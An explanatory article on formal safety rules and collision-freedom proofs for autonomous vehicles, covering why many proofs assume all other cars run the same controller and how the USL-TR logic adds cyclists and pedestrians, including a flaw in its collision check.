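# Including human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians in the safety rules of autonomous vehicles

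## What is a safety rule for an autonomous vehicle, and whom must it cover?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) does all the driving itself, at least within set conditions such as a mapped part of a city, and does not rely on a human driver to step in. This corresponds to levels 4 and 5 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) uses the same threshold. A car whose owner has to keep watching the road while software steers is not an AV in this sense.

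A non-autonomous road user is anyone on the road who is not being driven by software, such as a driver, motorcyclist, cyclist or pedestrian. Vulnerable road users are those without a vehicle body around them, such as cyclists and pedestrians. Mixed traffic contains both autonomous vehicles (AVs) and non-autonomous road users. *Considering human/machine interactions*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, adds emergency vehicles, construction crews and animals to the list of what an AV must handle.

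Driving software repeats a cycle many times a second. It senses by turning camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, plans by choosing a path and a speed, and then acts on the steering, brakes and motor. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) includes a further step between sensing and planning, in which the software estimates where each object will go next.

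The safety rules discussed here apply to planning, which often has two layers, according to Manas and colleagues. One layer picks a manoeuvre ("change lane to the left") and the other computes the exact trajectory. A rule can exclude a manoeuvre, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone, or set a limit that every trajectory must respect, such as a minimum distance to the car in front. Neither kind of rule helps if the sensors miss the car in front, which is a separate problem.

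Suppose an AV is about to turn across the oncoming lane into a side road. A human-driven car is approaching in that lane, a cyclist is already in the junction, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb of the side road. The AV's planner has to choose between going and waiting. Engineers call the AV whose decisions they are analysing the ego vehicle.

### Three things called a safety rule

The phrase "safety rule" can mean a traffic law, a machine-readable version of that law, or a condition that provably rules out collisions. These are easy to confuse, partly because one sentence about keeping a safe distance can serve as all three.

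If this junction is in Britain, the traffic law for it includes Rule 170 of the Highway Code. Schwammberger and Alves divide the wording in force when they wrote into four parts: a driver should watch out for road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross the road the driver is turning into, look all around before emerging, and not cross or join a road until there is a "safe gap". The rule is addressed to a person and doesn't specify where or when to watch out, or how long a safe gap is. But it is broad, because "road users" includes everybody at the junction.

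A machine-readable version has to fill those holes. Schwammberger and Alves reproduce one, from earlier work by Alves and colleagues, in linear temporal logic, a notation for saying that something holds always, eventually, or until something else happens. The part about giving way reads:

□ (watch(AV, JC, RU) ∧ cross(RU, JC) → give-way(AV, JC))

The box means "always", JC is the junction and RU is a road user. The formula means that at every moment, if the AV is watching the junction for a road user and that road user is crossing, the AV gives way. On the usual reading of such formulas, a vehicle that never watched the junction would also satisfy this one, because the "if" part would never be true. A computer checking the formula would accept that reading, although no driving instructor would accept it for Rule 170. The duty to watch therefore has to come from somewhere else in the model.

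The safe gap needs a decision too. Temporal logic can only treat "there is a safe gap" as a yes-or-no fact, with no account of what makes it true. Schwammberger and Alves therefore move to a logic that can describe space, and define a safe gap for the ego vehicle E as a free stretch of road at least as long as the vehicle's own size:

free ∧ ℓ ≥ size_E

The formula is precise, and a machine can check it. A human driver judging the same gap would mostly look at how fast the next car is coming. Speed does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the result only through how much road the model assigns to each car. Anyone who turns a traffic law into logic has to make choices like these, and Schwammberger and Alves are open about theirs. For instance, they say they assume that "watch out" means always, at intersections.

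Laws also conflict with one another. For example, a driver may have to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank the rules so that the software breaks a minor one to keep a major one. Avoiding a collision, for instance, comes before staying in the centre of the lane. Engineers add this ranking, so a rule model, the full and precise description of the road users and the rules the ego vehicle must follow, contains much that is not in the law.

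The third kind of safety rule is a proof condition. The property to be proved is usually collision freedom, which means that no two road users ever occupy the same space at the same time. The engineer looks for a condition on the ego vehicle's behaviour, such as "the distance to the car in front is never less than d_min", and shows mathematically that collision freedom follows from it. Manas and colleagues cite work by Rizaldi and colleagues, who wrote several traffic rules into Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs step by step, and verified rules such as safe-distance keeping. In that case the encoded law and the proof condition are the same, but they can differ. Researchers had already proved collision freedom in the spatial logic that Schwammberger and Alves extend when, by their account, nobody had yet used it to express traffic rules.

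Such a proof shows, in the wording of Manas and colleagues, that specific bad outcomes will not occur "under given assumptions". A proof about following distance has to assume something about how hard the car in front can brake. If that car hits a fallen tree and stops dead, it stops faster than any brakes could stop it. The two cars can then collide even though the theorem is still true, because its assumption about braking no longer holds.

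An autonomous vehicle that obeys the law can still crash, for example by turning on a green arrow into the path of a driver who has run a red light. It can also avoid a crash by breaking the law, as when it crosses a solid line.

The three also differ in whom they cover. The Highway Code covers anyone at the junction. An encoded rule covers only the kinds of road user that its language has symbols for. A proof covers only road users who behave as its assumptions require, and in many published proofs those are only other cars running the same program. Such a proof would not cover the driver, the cyclist or the pedestrian at the junction above.

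### What the AV can and cannot measure

Suppose that the AV's sensors work perfectly. It still has only part of what it needs.

| Road user | Open to measurement | Not open to measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver of the approaching car | Position, speed, whether the car is slowing, whether its indicator is flashing | Whether the driver has seen the AV, whether the indicator is on by mistake, whether the driver will brake |
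| Cyclist on the crossing | Position, speed, heading, an outstretched arm | Whether the cyclist will ride straight on, stop, or swerve round a pothole |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | Position, standing still, facing the road or away from it | Whether the pedestrian means to cross, is waiting for a friend, or is about to step out while reading a phone |

The entries in the right-hand column concern intention, attention and next action. In guidance on autonomous systems hosted by the University of York, Bloomfield and colleagues describe predicting intent as particularly challenging. Their examples are a pedestrian's body language and a parked car that may suddenly move into the lane. Human drivers often guess at such things by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and they are fairly good at it. Software can guess from statistics of past behaviour, but a guess that is right 99 times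 in 100 is too unreliable to base a proof on.

Whether the AV can turn safely depends on what the other driver does next. Suppose, for illustration, that the approaching car is 60 metres away and travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres per second, and the AV needs four seconds to complete its turn. If the driver holds that speed, the car arrives after 4.3 seconds, just after the AV has cleared the lane. If the driver accelerates at a modest 2 metres per second squared, the car arrives after about 3.5 seconds, while the AV is still in the lane. If the driver brakes at that same rate, the car stops about 12 metres short and the AV has time to spare. A better sensor would not distinguish these cases when the AV has to decide, because the car's position and speed are identical in all three and the driver has not yet acted.

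### Controllable and uncontrollable agents

This suggests sorting road users by whether the designer can control them, regardless of their legal category. The designer writes the program of a controllable agent, but cannot fix the future actions of an uncontrollable agent and has to treat them as unknown within limits.

"Controllable" and "uncontrollable" describe whether the designer can determine a road user's behaviour, not how well anyone drives. A careful driver with forty years' experience is therefore uncontrollable, while a badly programmed AV is controllable. The designer can program the AV to wait when the gap is too short, and it will do so unless the hardware fails. The designer can also observe that pedestrians usually obey a law requiring them to wait, but cannot make them obey it.

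The designer has weaker tools for uncontrollable agents. The designer can observe them and predict what they will do, or try to influence them. Bloomfield and colleagues note that an AV's actions will inevitably affect what human-driven vehicles do, and they mention proposals for lit signs on the outside of the car that display "waiting for you to cross". The most important tool for proofs is a bound on what an agent can do. The designer does not know where a pedestrian will be in four seconds, but if she can run no faster than 3 metres per second, she will be within 12 metres of where she stands now. That distance is greater than the width of most side roads, so an AV that refused to enter any place she might reach would never turn while she stood there. Much of the difficulty in writing safety rules for mixed traffic comes from bounds this wide.

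A road user can change category during a journey. Schwammberger and Alves's model labels each road user as autonomous or not, and includes an operation that switches the label, such as when a human takes over driving after a malfunction. This changes what a designer may assume about the car.

The mark for autonomous vehicles is the closest the model comes to separating controllable from uncontrollable agents, but it records only whether software is driving, not whose software it is. An AV from another maker counts as autonomous, yet the ego vehicle's designer did not write its program, cannot inspect it and will not know when it is updated. In that respect it is as uncontrollable as a person. However, it does not get drunk or look at a phone, and it probably behaves more consistently. Most importantly, its designer could agree to a common protocol for junctions, or a regulator could impose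 one. Until such a protocol exists, the prudent course is to assume bounds on the vehicle's behaviour, as for a human driver, though perhaps slightly tighter ones.

### Where driverless vehicles operate now

AVs from different makers already drive on the same streets in Las Vegas. Motional began carrying Uber passengers there with nobody at the wheel on 2 December 2026 (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). Its cars share the Strip with those of Zoox, Waymo and Tesla, according to *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (Modern Robotics, 2026).

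Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo had expanded its driverless service to 14 US cities by early September, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In late October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

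The largest claim outside the United States comes from the Chinese company Baidu. Its Apollo Go service had a "footprint" of 30 cities in October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on the company's third-quarter results. That figure seems to include places where Baidu is only testing. Baidu operates fully driverless cars in Shenzhen and Dubai, but its London trials began in July with safety staff in the cars, and *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 2027 as the target for removing the staff.

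California has the best public data. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses figures from the state's regulator, which show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. These rides are a small share of the traffic in a state of roughly 39 million people, and most of the vehicles a Waymo car meets there still have a human driver.

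## Why do many safety proofs cover only other automated vehicles?

In the 1990s a Californian research project called PATH (Partners for Advanced Transit and Highways) worked on a motorway where computers would steer and brake every car. The cars would travel in platoons, fast convoys with very small gaps. *AHS handouts* (2001), a set of university course notes on automated highways, gives a capacity of 8,000 vehicles per lane per hour, or one every 0.45 seconds, compared with 2,000 per hour on an ordinary motorway. According to the notes, the vehicles must be fully automated because people cannot react quickly enough to drive safely that close together. Drivers would hand over control on the way in, and an exit gate would check that they were fit to take it back.

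These cars would also have had their own lanes. *An Automated Highway System as the Platform for Defining Fault Tolerant Automotive Architectures and Design Methods* describes such a highway as a system of cooperating, fully automated vehicles on dedicated, protected lanes, isolated from all other vehicles. The vehicles exchange information with one another and with the road so they can negotiate manoeuvres and report faults. On a road like that, a proof that covers only equipped cars covers everyone on it. Later researchers mostly kept the assumption that every car is equipped but dropped the protected lanes.

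### The 2011 motorway proof

A 2011 proof shows most clearly how much a safety result can depend on the assumption. *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres*, by Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, set out to show that any number of cars can change lanes on a motorway without ever colliding. It was partly meant to fill gaps left by PATH. According to the paper, one PATH lane-change protocol ignored the case of cars on both the target lane and the lane beyond it. A later safety proof ignored the case of two cars heading for the same lane, and tolerated "safe collisions", meaning low-speed collisions.

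Their model starts from a traffic snapshot, a record of the whole motorway at one instant. It lists each car's position, speed and acceleration, along with the lanes the car reserves and the lanes it claims. A reservation is the space a car holds now, which is its own length plus the distance it needs to brake to a standstill. For example, a car 5 metres long that travels at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) and can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, so it reserves 80 metres of its lane. A claim is an equally long stretch of a neighbouring lane that the car signals it plans to enter. Hilscher and colleagues compare making a claim to setting the indicator.

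Claims may briefly overlap other cars' claims and reservations. Reservations must never overlap one another, and this is the safety property:

Safe ≡ ∀c, d: c ≠ d ⇒ ¬⟨re(c) ∧ re(d)⟩

Here re(c) is the reservation of car c, and the angle brackets mean "somewhere on the road". Safe means that no two cars ever reserve the same spot. Because a reservation includes the braking distance, Safe is stricter than merely requiring that cars don't collide, and two cars can violate it while they are still 70 metres apart.

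The proof does not use the 75 and 80 metres in the example. It is written in multi-lane spatial logic, a language invented for it, which can express that two stretches of road overlap or that one is free. Its inventors had originally included a way to measure length and were surprised to find that they did not need it.

The simpler version of the proof assumes perfect knowledge, meaning that each car's sensors detect the whole reservation of every nearby car, including the invisible braking distance. Each car's lane-change controller, a small program, then works as follows.

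1. The car claims the neighbouring lane.
2. If the claim overlaps any other car's claim or reservation, the car withdraws it and stays where it is.
3. If the claim is clear, the car turns it into a reservation within a fixed time and now holds space in both lanes.
4. The car moves across and gives up its reservation on the old lane.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. A1 is that the traffic starts in a safe snapshot. A2 is that every car has a distance controller, which keeps a safe snapshot safe while cars simply drive, speed up and slow down. For example, if the car ahead slows, the distance controller has to brake so that its own car's reservation shrinks in time. A3 is that every car has the lane-change controller.

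The proof uses induction to show that the first snapshot is safe and that no single change can make a safe snapshot unsafe. A1 covers the first snapshot, and A2 covers the passing of time and changes in a car's acceleration. A car can also make a claim, withdraw a claim or give up one of its two lanes, but none of these adds reserved space. The only other change, and the only dangerous one, is turning a claim into a reservation. The controller allows this only when the claim is clear of every other car, and the car's old reservation was already clear because the snapshot was safe. The new reservation consists of exactly those two pieces, so it is clear as well.

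Hilscher and colleagues carry out that last step for one arbitrary car and look only at the reservations that car makes itself. They can skip the other cars' reservations because every car runs the same controller, so the same argument applies to each. A proof that never considers more than two cars at a time therefore covers an unlimited number.

Linker, in *Spatial Reasoning about Motorway Traffic Safety with Isabelle/HOL*, later used a computer to check a version of the theorem, which explicitly assumes that all vehicles obey the distance rule and the lane-change rule. Schwammberger (2018), in *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, tested the controller with UPPAAL, a program that searches through the states a system can reach. No collision was reachable with three cars on four lanes, but all three had the same constant speed, so the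 test did not test A2. It also showed that the original controller lacked liveness, the guarantee that something good eventually happens, and Schwammberger had to extend it.

### One car without the controller

Suppose an AV is in the middle lane at 30 metres per second, with 75 metres reserved beyond its front bumper. A human driver in the next lane, 40 metres ahead, moves across without indicating. As soon as her car enters the middle lane, it occupies space that the AV has reserved, so Safe is false. The guarantee no longer holds for the AV, even though it made no claim, stayed in its lane and kept its distance.

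The induction breaks where the driver's car went from holding one lane to holding two with no check in between. The proof does not cover that change from the AV's side, because under A3 her car was responsible for the check. The model cannot strictly represent what she did, since a car can reserve a new lane only if it has claimed it. The nearest equivalent is a claim that becomes a reservation in the same instant, without the check.

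This does not necessarily lead to a crash. If she keeps travelling at the same speed as the AV, the AV can slow down slightly and restore the gap. But the theorem does not cover any snapshot after the first overlap, because A2 only requires the distance controller to keep a safe snapshot safe, not to recover from an unsafe one.

A driver can also break A2 without leaving her lane. Suppose she is 80 metres behind the AV, with the same speed and brakes, and her reservation ends 5 metres short of it. The AV then brakes at 6 metres per second squared for a queue. If she takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the gap shrinks to about 73 metres, but she still needs 75 metres to stop, so Safe fails. She would still stop in time, but if she were looking at her phone and took four seconds to respond, she would hit the AV at nearly 80 kilometres an hour.

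Drivers do such things often. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) analyses recordings of human driving at a German and a Chinese merging section. In both countries, roughly a quarter of lane changes left less than the safe distance to the car behind. Drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time in the German recordings and about 4% in the Chinese ones. The recordings come from a dataset that focuses on dense interactions, so a quiet motorway would probably have fewer violations. The study's safe distance also includes a one-second reaction time, which the reservations above do not. But if anything like a quarter of lane changes leave too little room, A3 describes human traffic poorly.

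### Asking the car behind

Perfect knowledge is unrealistic even among machines, because a car's sensors cannot directly measure another car's braking distance. Hilscher and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which each car has access to its own reservation but only to the physical size of the others. In this version, a car preparing to change lanes cannot detect when a car far behind it on the target lane is moving so fast that the other car's reservation reaches its claim.

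Before changing lanes, the car therefore broadcasts a request, and a helper car answers yes or no. The helper must be in the target lane, behind the claim, and not changing lanes. It answers yes only if its reservation does not reach the claim, and it then refuses requests from any other car to move into the gap. Every car must have this helper program as well as the lane-change controller. A fourth assumption, A4, requires each car's view to extend at least as far as the longest reservation any car could have.

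A human driver will not answer the AV's request. When no reply arrives in time, the AV changes lane only if the target lane is clear as far as its view extends. Otherwise it withdraws its claim. The manoeuvre is therefore safe without a reply, but it requires a long stretch of clear lane. If the fastest car on the motorway travels at 180 kilometres an hour and the car with the weakest brakes can slow at only 5 metres per second squared, the view has to extend more than 250 metres. One human-driven car within that distance behind the space the AV has claimed would keep it in its lane, so in ordinary traffic the AV might hardly ever change lane.

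Linker's machine-checked version confirms that something has to make up for the missing knowledge. Linker constructs a snapshot in which a car changing lanes detects no overlap, but the car behind it does because it knows its own braking distance. The original rules allow this. The repaired lane-change rule refers to what the other car knows, and Linker concludes that vehicles would have to pass information to one another.

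A lane-change controller can also work without messages from other cars. In *Linking Spatial and Dynamic Models for Traffic Maneuvers*, Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski call it impractical to require that all cars be automated and able to communicate, and they want their car to drive safely among ordinary ones. Olderog and Ravn had both worked on the 2011 proof. Before a lane change, their controller measures the distance to the next car behind in the target lane and compares it with the longest braking distance that any car could have. It also checks that no car in the lane beyond is signalling to move into the target lane. These checks rule out some safe lane changes, but they don't require a reply from other cars.

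Their theorem still requires every car to have the controller, "or that its driver manually follows its protocol". Such a driver would have to signal every lane change, look for other people's signals, allow for the worst brakes on the motorway and give up her plan whenever there was any doubt. Driving instructors teach something similar, but the recordings that Esterle and colleagues studied suggest that many drivers don't continue to drive that way.

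### Why leave drivers out?

Several reasons lie behind the restriction, and they are not equally good.

The strongest technical reason is symmetry. If every car has the same controller, one local argument covers all of them. Without symmetry, an engineer needs a separate argument for each kind of road user, and rules that make sense locally can clash when several cars apply them at once. *Adaptive Cruise Control*, by Loos, Platzer and Nistor, gives an example. A car that wants to change lane might signal the car ahead to speed up and the car behind to slow down, which is reasonable for those three cars. But if two cars do this at the same time with another car between them, the middle car is asked to both speed up and slow down, which it cannot do.

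Messages are useful because they reveal intentions, which sensors cannot measure. The program that broadcasts an AV's intention also controls what the AV does next, so the message is reliable as long as the hardware works. A human driver, however, may signal a turn and then not make it.

The choice of road only partly explains why many safety proofs cover only other automated vehicles. Motorways exclude pedestrians and cyclists, so a motorway proof can leave them out without assuming anything false. But human drivers use every existing motorway, so the choice of road doesn't justify leaving them out.

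Finally, PATH was designed for full automation, and some later researchers still aim for it. In *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, Phan-Minh (2019) argues that if all self-driving cars kept to one behavioural contract, each could be far more certain of what the others would do. Phan-Minh acknowledges that these cars will probably have to share the road with people until a fully automated infrastructure exists. The added predictability is a good reason to agree on a contract early, but it does not make the contract safe to rely on when most of the surrounding vehicles have human drivers.

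### The same scheme at a junction

*Imperfect Knowledge in Autonomous Urban Traffic Manoeuvres* (Schwammberger, 2017) extends the reservation scheme to urban traffic, using an extended language called urban multi-lane spatial logic. It divides a junction into segments, each either fully occupied or empty. An approaching car claims every segment on its path at once and broadcasts the list. Every car already on the junction or approaching from another direction is a potential helper, and all of them must reply yes. If any car replies no or doesn't reply, the approaching car withdraws its claim and tries again later, stopping at the entrance if necessary.

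The paper considers only fully autonomous cars and does not model human drivers. It refers the reader to other work for cases in which people enter a car's safety envelope, the space the car has reserved.

In the earlier example, the AV is trying to turn across an oncoming lane while a human-driven car approaches, with a cyclist in the junction and a pedestrian at the kerb. The approaching car would count as a helper but would never answer, so the AV would wait until the car had passed. With a steady stream of such cars, the AV would wait indefinitely, which is inconvenient but safe.

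The cyclist is a more serious problem because multi-lane spatial logic treats a stretch of lane as free when no *car* reserves or claims it. A bicycle has no reservation, so a stretch with a cyclist in it can count as free. The controller could then pass all its checks and drive the AV into her. A real AV would presumably have another system to prevent this, but the proof would not cover that system. Schwammberger and Alves later extended the logic to include road users such as cyclists.

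### Motorway rules taken from the law

Researchers who translate traffic law into logic also tend to begin with motorways, but their restriction is milder. Rizaldi and Althoff's *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* encodes part of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. They chose motorway rules because they expect fully autonomous vehicles to become legal there first, and because rules for towns would also have to cover pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming traffic. Esterle and colleagues encode traffic rules for German dual carriageways and leave out those that involve pedestrians or cyclists.

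Neither set of rules requires the surrounding cars to run any particular software. Each checks the behaviour of one vehicle in whatever traffic it meets, so Esterle and colleagues could apply theirs to human drivers. The drawback is that compliance alone does not prove that no collision will occur.

Rizaldi and Althoff want to settle who is liable after a collision. They argue that an AV cannot be held responsible if it provably obeyed the rules. One of their formulas suits this aim poorly. The treaty requires road users to avoid damaging others, and the formula turns this into a requirement that the AV never occupy the same space as another road user, regardless of who caused the overlap. If a driver runs into the back of an AV that is standing in a queue, the AV has violated the formula. A person reading the treaty would not blame the AV, but the flaw is easy to miss in a model where nobody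 drives badly.

### What other proofs require of the other cars

The restriction is not peculiar to spatial logic. Loos and colleagues use a different method, which describes the motion of cars with differential equations, and they too prove collision freedom for any number of cars on a motorway. Each car has adaptive cruise control. Their proof starts with two cars, a leader and a follower, and the follower may accelerate only while this condition holds:

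x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

Here x is position and v is speed, with f for the follower and l for the leader. A is the highest acceleration, b the weakest emergency braking, B the strongest, and ε the longest reaction time. The left side is where the follower would stop if it accelerated fully until it could react and then braked weakly. The right side is where the leader would stop if it immediately braked as hard as possible. For two cars at 30 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 5, B = 8 and a reaction time of one second, the gap must exceed about 77 metres.

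The leader, by contrast, may brake or accelerate at will within those physical limits, so it could be driven by a person and this part of the proof would still hold. But Loos and colleagues then extend the result to a whole motorway, where every car is also a follower, so a human driver would have to keep the 77 metres too. A car may also enter a lane only if it leaves a safe gap in front and behind, which a driver who cuts in does not do. This model still requires less of human drivers than the 2011 one. They don't have to announce anything, and a sufficiently careful driver with bounded reactions would satisfy it.

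*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) assumes much more. In its model, cars move on a grid, and each one always keeps a backup plan of braking as hard as possible until it stops. When two intended moves conflict, the cars exchange requests and compare token counts, which record how long each has gone without making progress. The car with the most tokens gets priority. The safety theorem assumes that every car follows this protocol, that messages arrive without error, that cars know the intentions of others nearby, and that traffic lights control every junction. *Rules of the Road* lists pedestrians and cyclists as future work.

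The paper also proves liveness, meaning that every car eventually reaches its destination, but only when there are too few cars to fill the smallest loop of road. In simulations on three maps, with 100 runs each, no cars collided. On average, between 36% and 77% of the cars had arrived when the runs ended, depending on the map. Every simulated car followed the protocol, so the runs test whether it works as designed but cannot show what happens when somebody ignores it.

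Cai and colleagues have a fair argument for their approach. Many methods plan for a single car without stating exactly how the others are supposed to behave, so they cannot give a complete guarantee. Critics can at least compare an explicit assumption with real traffic. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) still takes this approach. In it, a central program allots each coordinated vehicle a free space, and the safety result depends on every vehicle staying inside its own.

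### What still holds in mixed traffic

These theorems are correct, and they may be close to what an operator needs for a fleet on a closed road. They show that the rules are consistent, meaning that cars never force one another into a collision if they all follow the rules. Linker points out that cars that do not drive at all are also safe, so this is a modest achievement by itself.

Part of the 2011 argument still holds when people drive some of the cars. The step in which a car turns a claim into a reservation depends only on that car's own check. If the AV allows for the longest braking distance that any car behind it could have, as Olderog and colleagues propose, its lane changes will not create an overlap, whoever drives the other cars. Nor will it create one by following another car, because its reservation is long enough for it to stop even if the car in front stops instantly. The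 driver ahead therefore does not have to follow any protocol. This ignores delays in sensing and braking, which would lengthen the reservation.

The AV is no longer protected when other people move towards it. It cannot prevent a driver from cutting into its reserved space or hitting it from behind. The original proof relied on the other vehicles' controllers to prevent both.

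## How have people been written into rule models?

The reservation scheme for junctions has no symbol for a cyclist or a pedestrian. Schwammberger and Alves added ways to represent both in 2021, because the Highway Code rules they wanted to encode mention them. They named the result Urban Spatial Logic for Traffic Rules (USL-TR). They tried to change as little of the older logic as possible, so the new logic is easy to follow. But one old formula no longer fits the new definitions, so an AV's collision check can miss a cyclist.

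### A flag, a new symbol and a dot on the road

The older logic has a list of identifiers, one for each car. USL-TR adds cyclists, motorcyclists and human-driven cars to that list and gives every entry a flag called aut, which is true (1) for an AV and false (0) otherwise. In the paper's example, A, B and E are autonomous cars and M is a cyclist, so aut is 1 for A, B and E and 0 for M.

The model has no other way to record that M rides a bicycle. Schwammberger and Alves defend this by arguing that their three Highway Code rules don't distinguish between kinds of road user either. They would like a later version to make that distinction, since a cyclist may be slower than a motorcyclist.

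Formulas refer to road users mainly through their reservations, and USL-TR has two symbols for these:

- re(c) is true of a stretch of road if c has reserved all of it and aut(c) is true.
- ru(c) is true of a stretch of road if c has reserved all of it and aut(c) is false.

In the older logic, re(c) had no condition about autonomy. The new condition is the only change to it.

When a human takes over from the software, the operation switch(C) reverses the flag of road user C. The car keeps its position, reservations and claims, but formulas must now use ru instead of re for its reservations.

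Everything else that the rules mention is a static object, written ob(o). This includes pedestrians as well as stop signs, give-way signs and traffic lights. A static object is a point on a lane, with no length. One operation places it there and another removes it.

The model treats pedestrians as static because its graph of the road contains only lane segments and crossing segments. It has no pavement, so someone walking towards the kerb has no location in it. Schwammberger and Alves place a pedestrian on the road once she is about to cross, with a dot on every lane she would have to cross. They compare this to a virtual crosswalk that appears when somebody wants to use it and takes up the whole width of the road. In their view, she needs no size because Rule 170 only requires the AV to register that she is there.

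Representing a pedestrian as a dot leaves out her direction, her speed and her approach to the kerb. The model therefore doesn't distinguish a child running into the road from a man with a walking frame, or a person stepping off the near kerb from one about to reach the far kerb. Some other part of the car also has to decide when to place the dot, which depends on whether the pedestrian means to cross. That decision is probably the hardest part of the problem.

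### Rule 170 at the junction

Suppose the AV, E, is waiting in British traffic to turn right across the oncoming lane into a side road. In the notation of the paper's right-turn example, its path is ⟨6, c3, c2, c1, 1⟩, meaning that it leaves lane 6, passes through the crossing segments c3, c2 and c1, and enters lane 1 of the side road. The cyclist, M, is on c1, where the AV's path crosses the oncoming lane. The human-driven car, H, is still approaching. The pedestrian wants to cross the side road, so there is a dot for her on each of its lanes.

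Schwammberger and Alves write separate formulas for the parts of Rule 170. In these formulas, cs means "on a crossing segment", ℓ is the length of a stretch, the angle brackets mean "somewhere in view", and ⌢ means "followed along the road by".

1. **Safe gap.** The AV needs free space in the junction that is at least as long as itself:

   sg_I(E) ≡ ⟨(re(E) ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ ≥ size_E ∧ cs)⟩

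   The AV's reservation is still on the lane. After it comes some free lane, and then a long enough free stretch of junction.

2. **Potential collision.** The AV first claims all three crossing segments. It then checks whether anyone else has a reservation or a claim that overlaps its own claim:

   pc(c) ≡ c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨cl(ego) ∧ (re(c) ∨ cl(c))⟩

If this is true for any road user c, the AV withdraws its claim and tries again later. This formula stands for "watch out for road users".

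3. **Pedestrian ahead.** The AV checks for a pedestrian's dot within a set distance d_p, with nothing in between:

   pa(E) ≡ ⟨re(E) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ < d_p) ⌢ ob(Ped)⟩

4. **Give way.** A small controller brakes when pa(E) becomes true and accelerates again when it becomes false. Schwammberger and Alves assume that the braking is strong enough for the AV to stop before it reaches her.

Replacing Ped with Stop in the pedestrian formula, and d_p with another distance, gives their formula for detecting a stop sign.

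In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) use a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks attached, to order the checks an AV makes at a junction. The AV may start looking for a safe gap only if there is no potential collision and no pedestrian ahead. It may enter only if both conditions still hold and there is a safe gap. Otherwise it repeats all the checks. They planned to verify the automaton by computer but had not yet done so.

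### The collision check and the cyclist

Schwammberger and Alves say that the potential-collision check also covers non-autonomous road users, because these now have identifiers too. With M on c1, the check should be true, but under their definitions it is not.

If c is M, the first condition holds because she is not the ego vehicle. The AV has claimed c1, so cl(ego) is true there. But re(M) requires aut(M), which is false, so re(M) is false even though M has reserved c1.

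That leaves cl(M), which is true only if M has made a claim. In the paper's example, she has reservations but no claim. This is natural, because a road user makes a claim to show where she plans to go next, and M is already in the junction. Schwammberger's older urban model likewise requires every car to reserve some part of the road at all times, but makes claims optional. Since re(M) and cl(M) are both false, pc(M) is false and the check misses her.

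The formula probably predates the flag, coming from a version of the logic in which re(c) applied to everybody, and stayed the same when re(c) became narrower. The 2022 automaton also uses pc(c). All this is inferred from the published definitions, not from a crash or a failed test. Schwammberger and Alves's intention is clear, and a programmer would probably notice the problem the first time a simulated bicycle crossed the junction. But the error would matter in a program that checks formulas, because such a program works only from the definitions.

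The repair is to add the symbol that USL-TR already has for non-autonomous road users:

pc′(c) ≡ c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨cl(ego) ∧ (re(c) ∨ **ru(c)** ∨ cl(c))⟩

Now ru(M) is true on c1, the check detects her, and the AV waits.

The switch operation shows why the repair matters for cars too. Suppose E is waiting for another autonomous car, A, to clear the junction when A's software fails and the person inside takes over. The flag changes, re(A) becomes false, and the unrepaired check no longer detects A. E could then stop waiting just when A has become harder to predict.

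The original safety property has the same weakness. It requires that no two reservations overlap, and it uses re for both. With the new meaning of re, the property would hold even if the AV's reservation covered the cyclist, so it also needs ru.

### Does the "free" condition catch her?

The AV also needs a safe gap, and the formula for that gap uses *free* where the collision check uses re(c). USL-TR takes *free* from the earlier urban logic. In Schwammberger's definition for the motorway logic, a stretch of lane is free if no car in view occupies any part of it, and the definition has no condition about autonomy. If the urban version works the same way, M does make c1 not free, because she is on the list of identifiers.

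However, the safe-gap formula only requires a free stretch as long as the AV, beginning where the AV enters the junction. If each crossing segment is 4 metres long and the AV is 5 metres long, the 8 free metres of c3 and c2 are enough, so the formula is true even with M on c1. If she were on c3 or c2, it would be false and the AV would wait.

Her position also affects the pedestrian check, which requires an unbroken free stretch between the AV and the pedestrian. M is in that stretch, so pa(E) is false and the AV does not register the pedestrian either. The table gives the results of the checks, assuming d_p is long enough to reach the side road.

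| Check, with the cyclist on c1 | Formulas as published | With ru(c) added |
|---|---|---|
| Potential collision with the cyclist | Not detected | Detected |
| Pedestrian ahead | Not detected | Not detected |
| Safe gap | Found | Found |
| What the AV may do | Enter the junction | Wait |

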